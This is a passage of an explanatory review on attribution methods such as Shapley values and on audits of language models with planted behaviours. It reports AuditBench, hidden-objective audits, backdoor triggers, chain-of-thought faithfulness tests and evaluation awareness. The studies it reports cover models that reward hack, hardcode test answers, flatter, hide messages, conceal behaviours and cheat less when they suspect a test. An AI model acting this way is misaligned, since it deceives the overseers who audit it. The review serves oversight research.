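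### Tests on larger models

Many recent studies of language models have returned to deletion tests. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) used them to compare several methods, including LIME and a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values, on six models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) used masking on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Several existing methods did well when one short passage contained the answer, but all did much worse on film reviews, where many words convey the sentiment. Credit files may be more like the reviews, with evidence spread over many entries.

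*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted known cues in film reviews by making actors' names predict the sentiment. The researchers found that certain components in the later layers of a language model responded to these names and changed its prediction. They based a new attribution method on those components, and it separated the shortcuts from other words better than existing methods did. But they designed the method after studying the same kind of shortcut, so it still needs testing on other kinds.

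Other studies attribute a model's behaviour to features inside it instead of to its inputs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 internal features with the effects of strengthening or weakening them. The correlation for the size of the effects was between 0.26 and 0.28, and SHAP did not reliably predict their direction. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with planted triggers that made them answer in French. It found that a feature can rank highly because it helps produce the French text, even though changing it doesn't control the trigger.

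*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests methods that trace a language model's answers to its training documents. The researchers trained models on invented facts, so only the documents containing a fact could have taught it to the model. The same design could also work for prompts. If an invented fact appeared in only one sentence of a prompt, a model that stated it correctly must have used that sentence. Using an invented fact would also rule out answers from memory, which prompt attribution can't trace.

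### Do artificial networks resemble deployed ones?

The main objection to these tests is that a network trained on cartoon birds or made-up tokens may not behave like a deployed model. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their images lack some of the difficulties of real ones, and recommend also testing on natural images. *AttributionLab* (2023) acknowledges that its synthetic data may look "primitive" but argues that it provides a controlled setting for examining methods before anyone deploys them.

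The case for laboratory tests is stronger when a method fails them than when it passes. If a method can't find a watermark that entirely determines the label, an auditor has little reason to trust it with subtler cues. Success is harder to generalize, as the results for BERT and the LSTM show. A failure counts against a method only if the test and the method define importance in the same way, and the definitions differed when KernelSHAP was tested on the three-feature table.

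Training on incomplete examples makes the ground truth cleaner because the network learns to handle missing parts, but most deployed models have had no such training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires it in its definition of faithfulness for language models. An attribution must predict the effects of interventions, and the model must have been trained on the kinds of altered input those interventions produce. An attribution based on deleting sentences would therefore not qualify as faithful for an ordinary chat model unless the model had been trained on text with similar gaps.

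To make the tests more relevant, Zhou and colleagues suggest a "dry run" before analysing a real model. Developers would train similar models that are certain to rely on a known feature, then check whether the planned method finds it. For a credit model, they could assign random outcomes to past applications, add a phrase to those marked as refusals and retrain a copy of the model. They would need access to the weights or a fine-tuning service to do this with a large language model, or to plant a more complex behaviour in one for auditors to find.

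## Proofs about what Shapley values cannot tell

Some of the low scores in the tests on artificial networks arose because the tests and the attribution methods defined importance differently. Proofs published since 2022 show that such definitions can differ so much that even an exact Shapley value may provide no information about how the output would respond to a change in an input. It can also give credit to a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction and none to the feature that determines it.

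### Models with one input

Suppose a model has a single input, $x$, spread evenly between −1 and 1. With one feature there is only one possible order, so the Shapley value is the prediction minus the average prediction:

$$\phi = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

The interventional and conditional versions are the same here because there is no other input for $x$ to be correlated with.

Suppose $f(x) = 10x$ and the average prediction is zero. At $x = 0$, the prediction and the Shapley value are both zero. Raising $x$ by 0.1 still raises the output by 1, though an auditor might conclude from the Shapley value that the model ignores $x$. The model $f(x) = -10x$ has the same Shapley value at this point, but the same change lowers its output by 1.

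Nonzero values can mislead too. If $f(x) = 1 - x^2$, the average prediction is 2/3. At $x = 0.5$ the prediction is 0.75, so the Shapley value is about 0.08. Raising $x$ to 0.6 lowers the prediction to 0.64, although a reader might take the positive value to mean that the prediction rises with $x$. The model $f(x) = x/6$ has exactly the same Shapley value at $x = 0.5$, and its prediction does rise with $x$.

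For the function $1 - x^2$, the inputs $x$ and $-x$ have the same prediction and so the same Shapley value. But raising the input increases the output when the input is negative and reduces it when the input is positive. The sign of the Shapley value therefore matches the direction of the response for exactly half of the inputs, which is no better than chance.

These values are all correct, but a Shapley value compares the current prediction with the average over the whole range of $x$, while the auditor is asking about a small change from the current value. The same difference matters in the Bank of England researchers' experiment with GPT, where energy inflation had a large Shapley value but GPT's response had already levelled off, so a further increase might have added nothing.

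### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that a whole class of methods has this problem. Their theorem covers any method that meets two conditions:

- Completeness. The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. For Shapley values, this is the efficiency property.
- Linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

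Interventional SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. Conditional Shapley values do not meet the second when inputs are correlated, which is why an unused input could get 0.45 in the earlier example. The one-input examples still apply to conditional Shapley values.

The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of models, in which a model can behave differently near the current input than farther away. Neural networks easily satisfy this requirement, but linear models do not because their slope is the same everywhere.

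The idea of the proof is to construct two models that have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways. Near the current input, one model's output rises and the other's falls. Further away, we can set the outputs however we like, so we choose them to make the two average predictions equal. In this example the current input is $x = 0$:

| | Share of inputs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
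| Output for $x$ below 0.1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Output for $x$ from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.05 | 4 | −4 |
| Output for $x$ above 0.2 | 0.40 | −1 | 0 |
| Average prediction | | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Shapley value at $x = 0$ | | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Change in output if $x$ rises to 0.15 | | +4 | −4 |

An auditor who sees only the Shapley value of 0.2 can't tell which model produced it. We could give both models any Shapley value we wanted by choosing other outputs for $x$ above 0.2.

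The construction extends to many features. In a model without interactions, the two conditions together imply that each attribution equals $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$, where $f_j$ is the function for feature $j$. So we can adjust the features one at a time.

Suppose the auditor uses a rule to decide from the attribution whether the output would rise or fall. If the rule gives "rise" with probability $p$ when the attribution is 0.2, it is right with probability $p$ for model A and $1-p$ for model B. The two success rates add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule can do better than a coin toss in the worst case. They obtained similar results for finding out whether a model relies on a spurious feature and for advising someone how to change an unfavourable decision.

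The theorem is about what people can infer from attributions that satisfy its two conditions. Sarpong and Commey misread it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but SHAP satisfies both conditions.

It is also a worst-case result, showing that misleading models exist within a rich class but not how often training produces one. Even simple models can be misleading, though. The preprint, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), gives polynomials for which the sign of the attribution is misleading at least a quarter of the time.

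The theorem concerns the attribution for a single input. Someone who has Shapley values for many values of $x$ can learn much more about the model. In a model without interactions, changing a feature from one level to another changes its interventional Shapley value by exactly as much as it changes the output. The curves that Buckmann and Joseph drew for unemployment therefore contain information about the model's response that a single bar in a SHAP chart does not.

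### Irrelevant features with high scores

A separate line of criticism comes from formal logic. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) starts from sufficient sets of features, which guarantee the prediction when fixed at their current values, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that stops being sufficient if any feature is dropped. Relevance depends on the case, so a feature can be relevant for one applicant and irrelevant for another.

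In one of their examples, the model has three inputs, each 0 or 1. It copies the second if the first is 1 and the third if the first is 0. When the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the model copies the second and outputs 0. Fixing the first two inputs guarantees this result, so the third is irrelevant. The third still has a Shapley value of 1/8, because some coalitions treat the first input as missing, and the model might then be copying the third.

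Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use an even starker example. A regression tree outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. If $x_1 = 0$, it outputs −0.5 when $x_2 = 0$ and 1.5 when $x_2 = 1$. All four combinations are equally likely, so the average output is 0.75. The case to explain is $x_1 = x_2 = 1$:

| Order of arrival | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
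| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | 0.25 |

The first input alone guarantees the prediction, yet it gets no credit because its two contributions cancel out. All the credit goes to the second input, although changing it would not change the prediction. Correlation doesn't explain this result, since the inputs are independent. The dummy property doesn't prevent it either, because $x_2$ changes the value of a coalition when $x_1$ is missing.

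Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no inputs to see how common such cases are. In 61.7 percent of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one for at least one case. In 1.9 percent, an irrelevant feature ranked first for at least one case.

These percentages make the problem look more frequent than it is, because each function has 16 cases and is counted if any one of them shows the problem. Of the roughly one million cases, about 10 percent ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, and 0.16 percent ranked an irrelevant feature first. The counts prove that the problem isn't confined to a few contrived examples. But trained models are not a random draw from all possible functions, so an economist can't use the counts to estimate how often the problem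 affects a GDP model.

### Is relevance the right standard?

In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) respond to the objection that Shapley values and relevance measure different things by arguing that an irrelevant feature should still get no credit. They prove that irrelevant features never appear in a minimal set of changes that alters the prediction. This is a strong argument in the case of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change, because a high score for an irrelevant feature would mislead the applicant.

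For other purposes the argument is weaker. In one of Marques-Silva and Huang's examples, the output is 1 only if the first input is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four inputs are 0, the output is 0. The first input is irrelevant but has the largest Shapley value, 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others. Yet the first input matters in a sense, because if it were 1, no change to the other three could affect the output. The positive value also correctly reflects that a first input of 0 makes an output of 1 more likely when the others are unknown, though it would be a mistake to read it as a reason for the prediction of 0.

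Another objection is that the counterexamples are toy models. The critics have since extended them to features with more than two values, models with several classes and continuous functions. In one continuous example, the relevant feature again gets a Shapley value of zero and the irrelevant one gets 0.5. The problem is therefore not limited to yes/no functions, though the new examples are still built to show it.

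A more general defence is that imperfect methods can still be useful. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* accepts many of the criticisms of explanation methods as guidance for research but opposes "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should use a method until its target has a perfect definition. This defence is reasonable if an analyst uses Shapley values to find things worth checking, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to certify that a model doesn't depend on a particular input.

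### Repaired definitions

The critics now blame the choice of $v$, the value of each coalition, rather than Shapley's formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) keep the formula but replace the average prediction with a yes/no test:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

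Under the new definition, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0 in the regression tree. A feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant, so the definition fully resolves the critics' objection.

The repair doesn't solve the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues identified. Their theorem doesn't apply directly to the repaired scores, because these always add up to 1 rather than to the difference in output. But in a model with one input, that input always gets a score of 1, so the models $10x$ and $-10x$ have the same score even though their outputs move in opposite directions.

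The repaired scores can also hide differences in the size of inputs' effects. An example is the model $10x_1 + 0.1x_2$ at the point (0, 0), where both inputs range from −1 to 1. Fixing either input alone at 0 doesn't guarantee an output of exactly zero, so each gets 0.5, although $x_1$ has a hundred times the effect of $x_2$. For numerical outputs, Létoffé and colleagues allow a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same. With a tolerance of 0.2, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. In this example, the user's choice of tolerance determines whether $x_2$ gets half the importance or none.

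The repaired scores are also difficult to compute. A fast algorithm computes ordinary Shapley values exactly for a class of logical circuits in which testing whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. As Huang and Marques-Silva pointed out in 2023, computing any score that is zero only for irrelevant features would also test relevance, so no fast algorithm can compute such a score for all these circuits unless P = NP. Relevance is easy to test in a single decision tree, but even there nobody has found an efficient way to compute the repaired scores exactly.

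The critics' software samples coalitions, and for complex models it checks the guarantee on only a limited set of data points. If those points were a nowcast's training data, the repaired scores could fail in the same way as conditional Shapley values. When each growth rate occurs only once in the data, every indicator seems to guarantee the prediction, so all indicators get equal scores.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the repaired scores with SHAP on several types of model by measuring how well their top five features agree, where 0 means no overlap. For boosted trees trained with XGBoost on three datasets, the average agreement was between 0.05 and 0.43. For single decision trees, it was between 0.69 and 0.84. They say the results show essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the single trees. Low agreement also doesn't show which ranking is better, since the two scores measure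 different things.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes assigning credit to groups of features instead of single ones. It proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that grouped attributions can handle those functions. Grouping helps when features act together, but it can't help with $10x$, which has only one feature.

### Do boosted trees escape?

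Shapley values can in principle mislead for boosted trees too, even when TreeSHAP computes them exactly. Models A and B in the table above are decision trees with three leaves each, as is Létoffé and colleagues' regression tree. Bilodeau and colleagues state their richness condition for functions made of straight segments, whereas trees produce steps. But their construction only needs a model flexible enough to change its output at inputs away from the current one, and a few extra leaves provide that flexibility.

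Boosted models with trees of depth one, like the Canadian GDP nowcast, avoid part of the problem because an irrelevant feature always has an interventional Shapley value of zero. Such a model adds up one curve per feature, and an irrelevant feature's curve must be flat, since otherwise changing that feature alone could change the nowcast. But a relevant feature can also get a value of zero where its curve is at its average height, as $10x$ is at $x = 0$ when $x$ averages zero.

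Economic relationships also tend to be simpler than a worst case. In a linear model, dividing a feature's interventional Shapley value by its distance from the mean gives the slope exactly. For $10x$ at $x = 0.3$, with a mean of zero, the value is 3 and the slope is 3/0.3 = 10. The division fails only at the mean, where both numbers are zero. If a relationship is smooth and nearly linear, this estimate will usually be close to the true slope.

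But forecasting models do contain exceptions, such as the downward bend in Buckmann and Joseph's curve for past unemployment. Where a curve bends down, a feature can have a positive Shapley value even though increasing it would lower the forecast. Economists can see the bend because they have few enough features to plot every curve. Rerunning a boosted model also takes little compute, and moving each of ten indicators up and down requires only 20 extra runs per forecast.

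The same checks are harder to run on a language model. A long prompt has hundreds of parts, each run takes longer, and words have no mean or slope. The theorem is no stricter for language models than for trees, but an auditor of a language model has fewer ways to notice when a Shapley value is misleading.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen for that task. They report that this simple approach can outperform many complex attribution methods. To find out whether raising $x$ from 0 to 0.1 increases the output of the model $10x$, an auditor needs only two runs, one at each value.

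The auditor needs a question specific enough to test, such as "If industrial production growth were one point higher and all other indicators stayed the same, would the nowcast rise by more than 0.1 points?" "Does the model depend on industrial production?" is too vague. The size of the change matters particularly for tree models, because a very small change usually has no effect, while a slightly larger one can cross a cut-off and make the nowcast jump. The auditor also has to decide whether the other indicators should stay fixed or move as they normally would, which is another form of the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values.

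When a question covers many possible changes, such as whether any small change to an application would reverse a refusal, the auditor can try changes at random. The preprint proves a guarantee for this direct querying that requires about 20,000 model evaluations. A boosted model can run these quickly, but a language model that takes one second per run would need about five and a half hours.

Fewer runs are often enough. If 1 percent of the possible changes would reverse the decision, 300 runs that each test a random change have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, since $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of features. But if only one change in a million would reverse the decision, 20,000 runs would probably find none.

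Direct queries also cover only what an auditor thinks to ask. Auditors can use Shapley values to choose which inputs to test first, as long as they don't skip an input just because its Shapley value is zero.

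## Audits of language models with planted behaviours

Most of the work in auditing a language model is deciding which questions to ask. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, describes audits in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* as a search for "concerning propensities before deployment". A model that secretly favours one country may behave normally in nearly every conversation, so the auditor often has no suspicious output to explain.

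Researchers test whether audits work by planting a behaviour in a model through training, then asking investigators to find it without telling them what it is. This gives ground truth about the model, at least for the planted behaviour.

### When an input explains a behaviour

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours. Four of them show how much, or how little, prompt attribution could tell an auditor:

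| Planted behaviour | What sets it off | What prompt attribution could show |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering the user | Nothing in particular | Nothing, since no part of the prompt makes a difference |
| Giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers | The user's employer | The employer, if the prompt mentions it |
| Hiding messages about AI welfare in the output | Signs that the output will serve as training data | Those signs, once someone has noticed the messages |
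| Becoming much more peppy as a conversation goes on | The length of the conversation | Credit spread over many earlier turns |

If a model flatters the user in 90 percent of its answers whatever the prompt contains, every coalition of prompt sentences has a value of 0.9. Each sentence then correctly gets a Shapley value of zero, but this is useless to the auditor because the whole behaviour is in the baseline output.

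Suppose a model gives purely positive feedback 95 percent of the time if the prompt contains "I work at Anthropic" and 20 percent of the time otherwise. That sentence has a Shapley value of 0.75, which shows the auditor how much it affects the feedback. But attribution only covers sentences in the prompt, so an auditor who never mentions Anthropic won't find this effect.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

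A hidden objective is harder to trace to an input than a single habit, because it can produce many different habits. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), the objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in whatever scores a model's answers. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the researchers also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them identified it.

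Three successes in four attempts is encouraging, but four attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. An exact 95 percent confidence interval would run from 19 to 99 percent. The teams also couldn't repeat the exercise, because they now knew the answer.

The Anthropic researchers used two techniques that reveal what kinds of input the model has learned to predict, which can include the situations where a planted behaviour appears. One ends the prompt with the marker that opens a user's turn, so that the model writes the user's message instead of a reply. The other drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. Unlike attribution, neither technique measures how much an input affects an answer.

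### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

AuditBench replaces the human teams with a language model that can repeat an audit as often as needed. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the 14 behaviours in Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations in which the model showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which someone had observed the behaviour.

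Many of these models revealed their planted behaviours when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. The researchers collected prompts that drew out these admissions and had another model rewrite the answers to remove the revealing parts. They trained one version of each model to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the other version with a method called KTO, which also penalizes the original admissions and made the models less likely to reveal their behaviours.

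The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to give ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. It ran 16 audits for each model and tool:

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | A second model writes many openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
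| User sampling with a helper | The target writes user messages in many settings | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The target has to begin its replies with words chosen for it | 51.6% |
| The same three without a helper | The investigator writes the inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | Summaries of conversations run by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Changes the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

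The three best tools try many different inputs and need no access to the model's internals. The investigator did worse with them when it had to write the inputs itself, partly because it never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

None of AuditBench's 13 configurations uses Shapley values or any other prompt attribution, so it doesn't show whether attribution would help. The tools it tested are mostly for finding an input or a hypothesis worth investigating. Attribution would be more useful afterwards, for working out which part of a prompt exposed the behaviour.

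The scoring is also generous. An auditor of a real model would have to work out which of the ten guesses was right, and checking the nine wrong ones could take longer than the original investigation.

### How the planting affects the result

Text completion succeeded in 58.0 percent of audits overall, but it worked much better on models trained on documents than on models trained on conversations. On the former, it succeeded in 86.6 percent of audits with the milder training against confession and 82.6 percent with KTO. Since the four groups of models are equally large, its average on models trained on conversations must have been about 31 percent. A model that learned a behaviour from documents will readily produce similar documents, so much of the tool's success probably comes from the way the researchers planted the behaviour.

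The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and then with KTO. Nine of the 12 tools did worse on these models than ordinary chat did, and the best tool beat ordinary chat by 2.1 percentage points. With 224 audits per tool in this group, a gain that small could easily be due to chance.

Tools that read or change the model's internal activity followed a similar pattern. They raised the average success rate on the easiest group from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on both KTO groups. One of them, the sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity into features that people can label. On one of the easiest models, which was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 8 of 16 audits with the sparse autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. But that model was among the 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools, and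 the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 audits with two of the tools with helpers.

Accurate evidence didn't always lead to the right conclusion. One model hardcoded the answers to programming tests it couldn't pass. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were closely related to this behaviour, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An auditor can have the same trouble with a SHAP chart that correctly identifies an influential phrase but doesn't show why it matters.

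The models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers are the best example of input-level evidence. Ordinary chat rarely exposed them, and none of the internal tools helped. When the target was made to write user messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This suggested which input to test, and the investigator confirmed its effect by comparing how the model treated people from different AI companies. With the milder training against confession, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 audits on one model and 14 of 16 on the other.

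### A hint in the question

The closest match to an economist's known driver is a hint that researchers insert into a prompt. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a remark such as "I think the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the remark. The hint is the only difference between the prompts, so the experiment gives ground truth about one input, which researchers can compare with the model's own account of what mattered. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, applied this design to models trained to reason at length and found that they did not always mention the hints they had used.

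Random switching can make the mention rate look too low. Suppose a model switches to B on 10 of 100 questions after seeing the hint, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 3 of those cases. The apparent mention rate is 30 percent. If the model also switches to B on 5 of 100 questions when researchers simply ask again, only about half the switches are due to the hint, and the mention rate among those could be as high as 60 percent. With a strong hint that causes 80 switches, 5 random ones would hardly matter.

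*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several later studies. One compared three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, with similar models that weren't trained to reason, and found the reasoning models substantially more faithful. That study used only one set of questions and one kind of hint, in which the user favours an answer. The paper also describes a test on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the altered text. A changed answer shows that the text mattered, but the reasoning may still leave out something important.

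A model's explanation can leave out what caused its answer even when researchers haven't inserted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary yes/no questions and looked for contradictions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. At least one answer is wrong, and the arguments leave out whatever led the model to say "yes" twice, which could be a preference for agreeing or something about one of the rivers. Inserting a hint avoids this uncertainty about the cause, but researchers then learn only about the hints they thought to insert.

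All these tests depend on the model's written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". A prompt attribution doesn't need the written reasoning, because it compares only prompts and answers.

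### Networks that run a known algorithm

An inserted hint gives researchers a known input, but to check claims about a model's internal parts, they need a network whose workings they know. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, provides such a network by turning a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models.

Suppose such a program reads a loan file, sets an internal flag if it finds a missed payment, and recommends refusal if the flag is on. The researchers know which part of the network stores the flag. They can run the network on a file with no missed payments, replace the flag with the one from a file with a missed payment, and confirm that the recommendation changes to refusal. If an interpretability method credits some other part, they can tell that it is wrong without relying on economic or financial knowledge.

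Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that succeeds on them may fail elsewhere. InterpBench (2024) reduces this problem by training networks to follow a known algorithm, which gives them weights more like those of ordinary models. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) also includes ordinary language models, whose workings nobody fully knows. It tests how well a method finds the parts of a model that carry out a task, and how well it finds where the model stores an intermediate result. On the second test, the features of sparse autoencoders were no better than the model's raw neurons, which fits their modest results in AuditBench.

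Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers published in 2025, trace the steps between a prompt and an answer. To build one, the researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable approximation and calculate how much each internal feature contributes to later ones. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

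An attribution to the prompt alone would credit "Dallas" and "capital" but wouldn't show that the model had used Texas as a step. The replacement confirms that step, but the graph may still be incomplete because the approximation misses some of what the model does, possibly including a second route to "Austin".

### Does the appearance of a test change behaviour?

Auditors worry that a model may behave better when its prompt looks like a test. If so, the prompt's resemblance to a test is itself an input that drives the output, and an audit would overstate how safely the model behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI has written that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

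Most of the published figures measure how often a model recognizes a test. UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model from November 2026, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models separated test prompts from real conversations. But the two came from different collections, so the separation could partly reflect topic or style.

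In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2's system card, the safety document that accompanies the model. In 43 percent of the transcripts, a judge concluded that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The share was between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. Cheema points out that these figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Measuring that requires changing the signs that it is being tested and comparing its behaviour.

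In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) examined how agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what auditors usually fear. Telling the agents that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what it measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct or incorrect.

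A smaller experiment seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the prompt of a task designed to tempt models into cheating: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 percent.

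The two results may be compatible, because peralice's line also describes what the benchmark measures. Fable 5.2 might have responded to "agent behaviour" rather than to "benchmark". Running the same task with "This is a test", "This is a test of coding speed" and "This is a test of agent behaviour" would separate the two explanations. More tasks would also be worth trying, since peralice used one line in one environment and calls the work very tentative.

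Researchers have also changed the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) describes an example from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card. When Anthropic suppressed features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned less often that it was being tested and misbehaved more, as one would expect if awareness of the test had been restraining it. However, suppressing these features might also make a model less cautious in general. Changing internal activity can also mislead auditors in another way. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have.

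### Input attribution for signs of a test

Neither of these accounts of system cards describes attribution to parts of the prompt, but Singh and Chaudhary (2026) tried it in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* on two small Microsoft models, Phi-3 Mini and Phi-3 Medium. They gave each model a text and had it answer either "Evaluation" or "Deployment". They then used integrated gradients with a baseline of zero to explain the difference between the model's scores for the two words, and kept only the attributions for the text, leaving out those for their own instructions.

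In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5 percent of tokens, mostly multiple-choice markers and impersonal formatting, accounted for about 70 percent of the signal. In Phi-3 Medium, the top 5 percent accounted for about 45 percent. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that the smaller model matches surface patterns, while the larger one draws more on the whole context. The models' written reasoning supports this conclusion, with formatting and artificial-looking details as the main reason in 90 percent of cases for Phi-3 Mini and 60 percent for Phi-3 Medium.

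This result is partly due to the design of the prompts. A language model had written the 300 prompts to contrast in formatting or in how artificial the details looked, so there were few other differences for the attribution to pick up. The zero baseline may also have affected the result, as it did in the tests with planted shortcuts.

Singh and Chaudhary then had a language model rewrite 200 prompts, using phrases that the attribution had linked to real use. In six small models, this changed the answer from "Evaluation" to "Deployment" in 48 percent of cases on average. Changing the models' internal activity did so in 27 percent of cases, and doing both did so in 71 percent. This is only a limited check on the attribution, because the rewriting model was also told to replace generic names, remove test language and imitate a Slack message or an email. Those instructions might have worked just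 as well without the attributed phrases. A comparison with randomly chosen phrases would show how much the attributed ones contributed.

The experiment explains the models' judgements of whether a text came from a test, and the "behavioral flip rate" counts changes in those judgements. The rate doesn't measure whether the models became more or less honest, careful or obedient, because a model could recognize every test and still treat it like any other task.

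An auditor could use the Bank of England researchers' design to attribute the behaviour itself. The features might be three signs of a test: multiple-choice formatting, placeholder names and a statement that the task is a benchmark. The auditor could record how often the model cheats under each of the eight combinations of these signs, then calculate exact Shapley values. Measuring a cheating rate of about 34 percent to within 5 points takes roughly 350 runs, so all eight combinations would need about 2,800. That is expensive for long agent tasks but feasible for short ones.

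The auditor needs all eight versions because signs of a test can overlap. If the auditor removed only one sign at a time, every sign could look irrelevant, as with the repeated mentions of a missed payment.

It is also hard to remove signs of testing that nobody has noticed. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* starts from real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, so that the inputs look like ordinary use. This makes the test more realistic but does not show which signs had affected the model before.

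### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

The main objection to planted behaviours, which Sheshadri and colleagues concede, is that they may be easier to find than natural ones. They trained each behaviour into a model in a short, separate stage, and earlier research found that such training changes a small part of the model's internal activity in ways that people can read. A behaviour that emerges gradually from a long and varied training run may leave no such trace. Text completion succeeded on document-trained models, which suggests that the way researchers plant a behaviour can also make an auditor's prompts more effective.

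Other differences may make the AuditBench audits harder than audits of deployed models. The researchers trained the AuditBench models to hide their behaviours, which a model with an accidental habit may have no tendency to do. The investigator was also a small model with a limited budget. The 58 percent is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what an auditor would find in a deployed model. The comparisons between tools are more useful, though they also changed with the training method.

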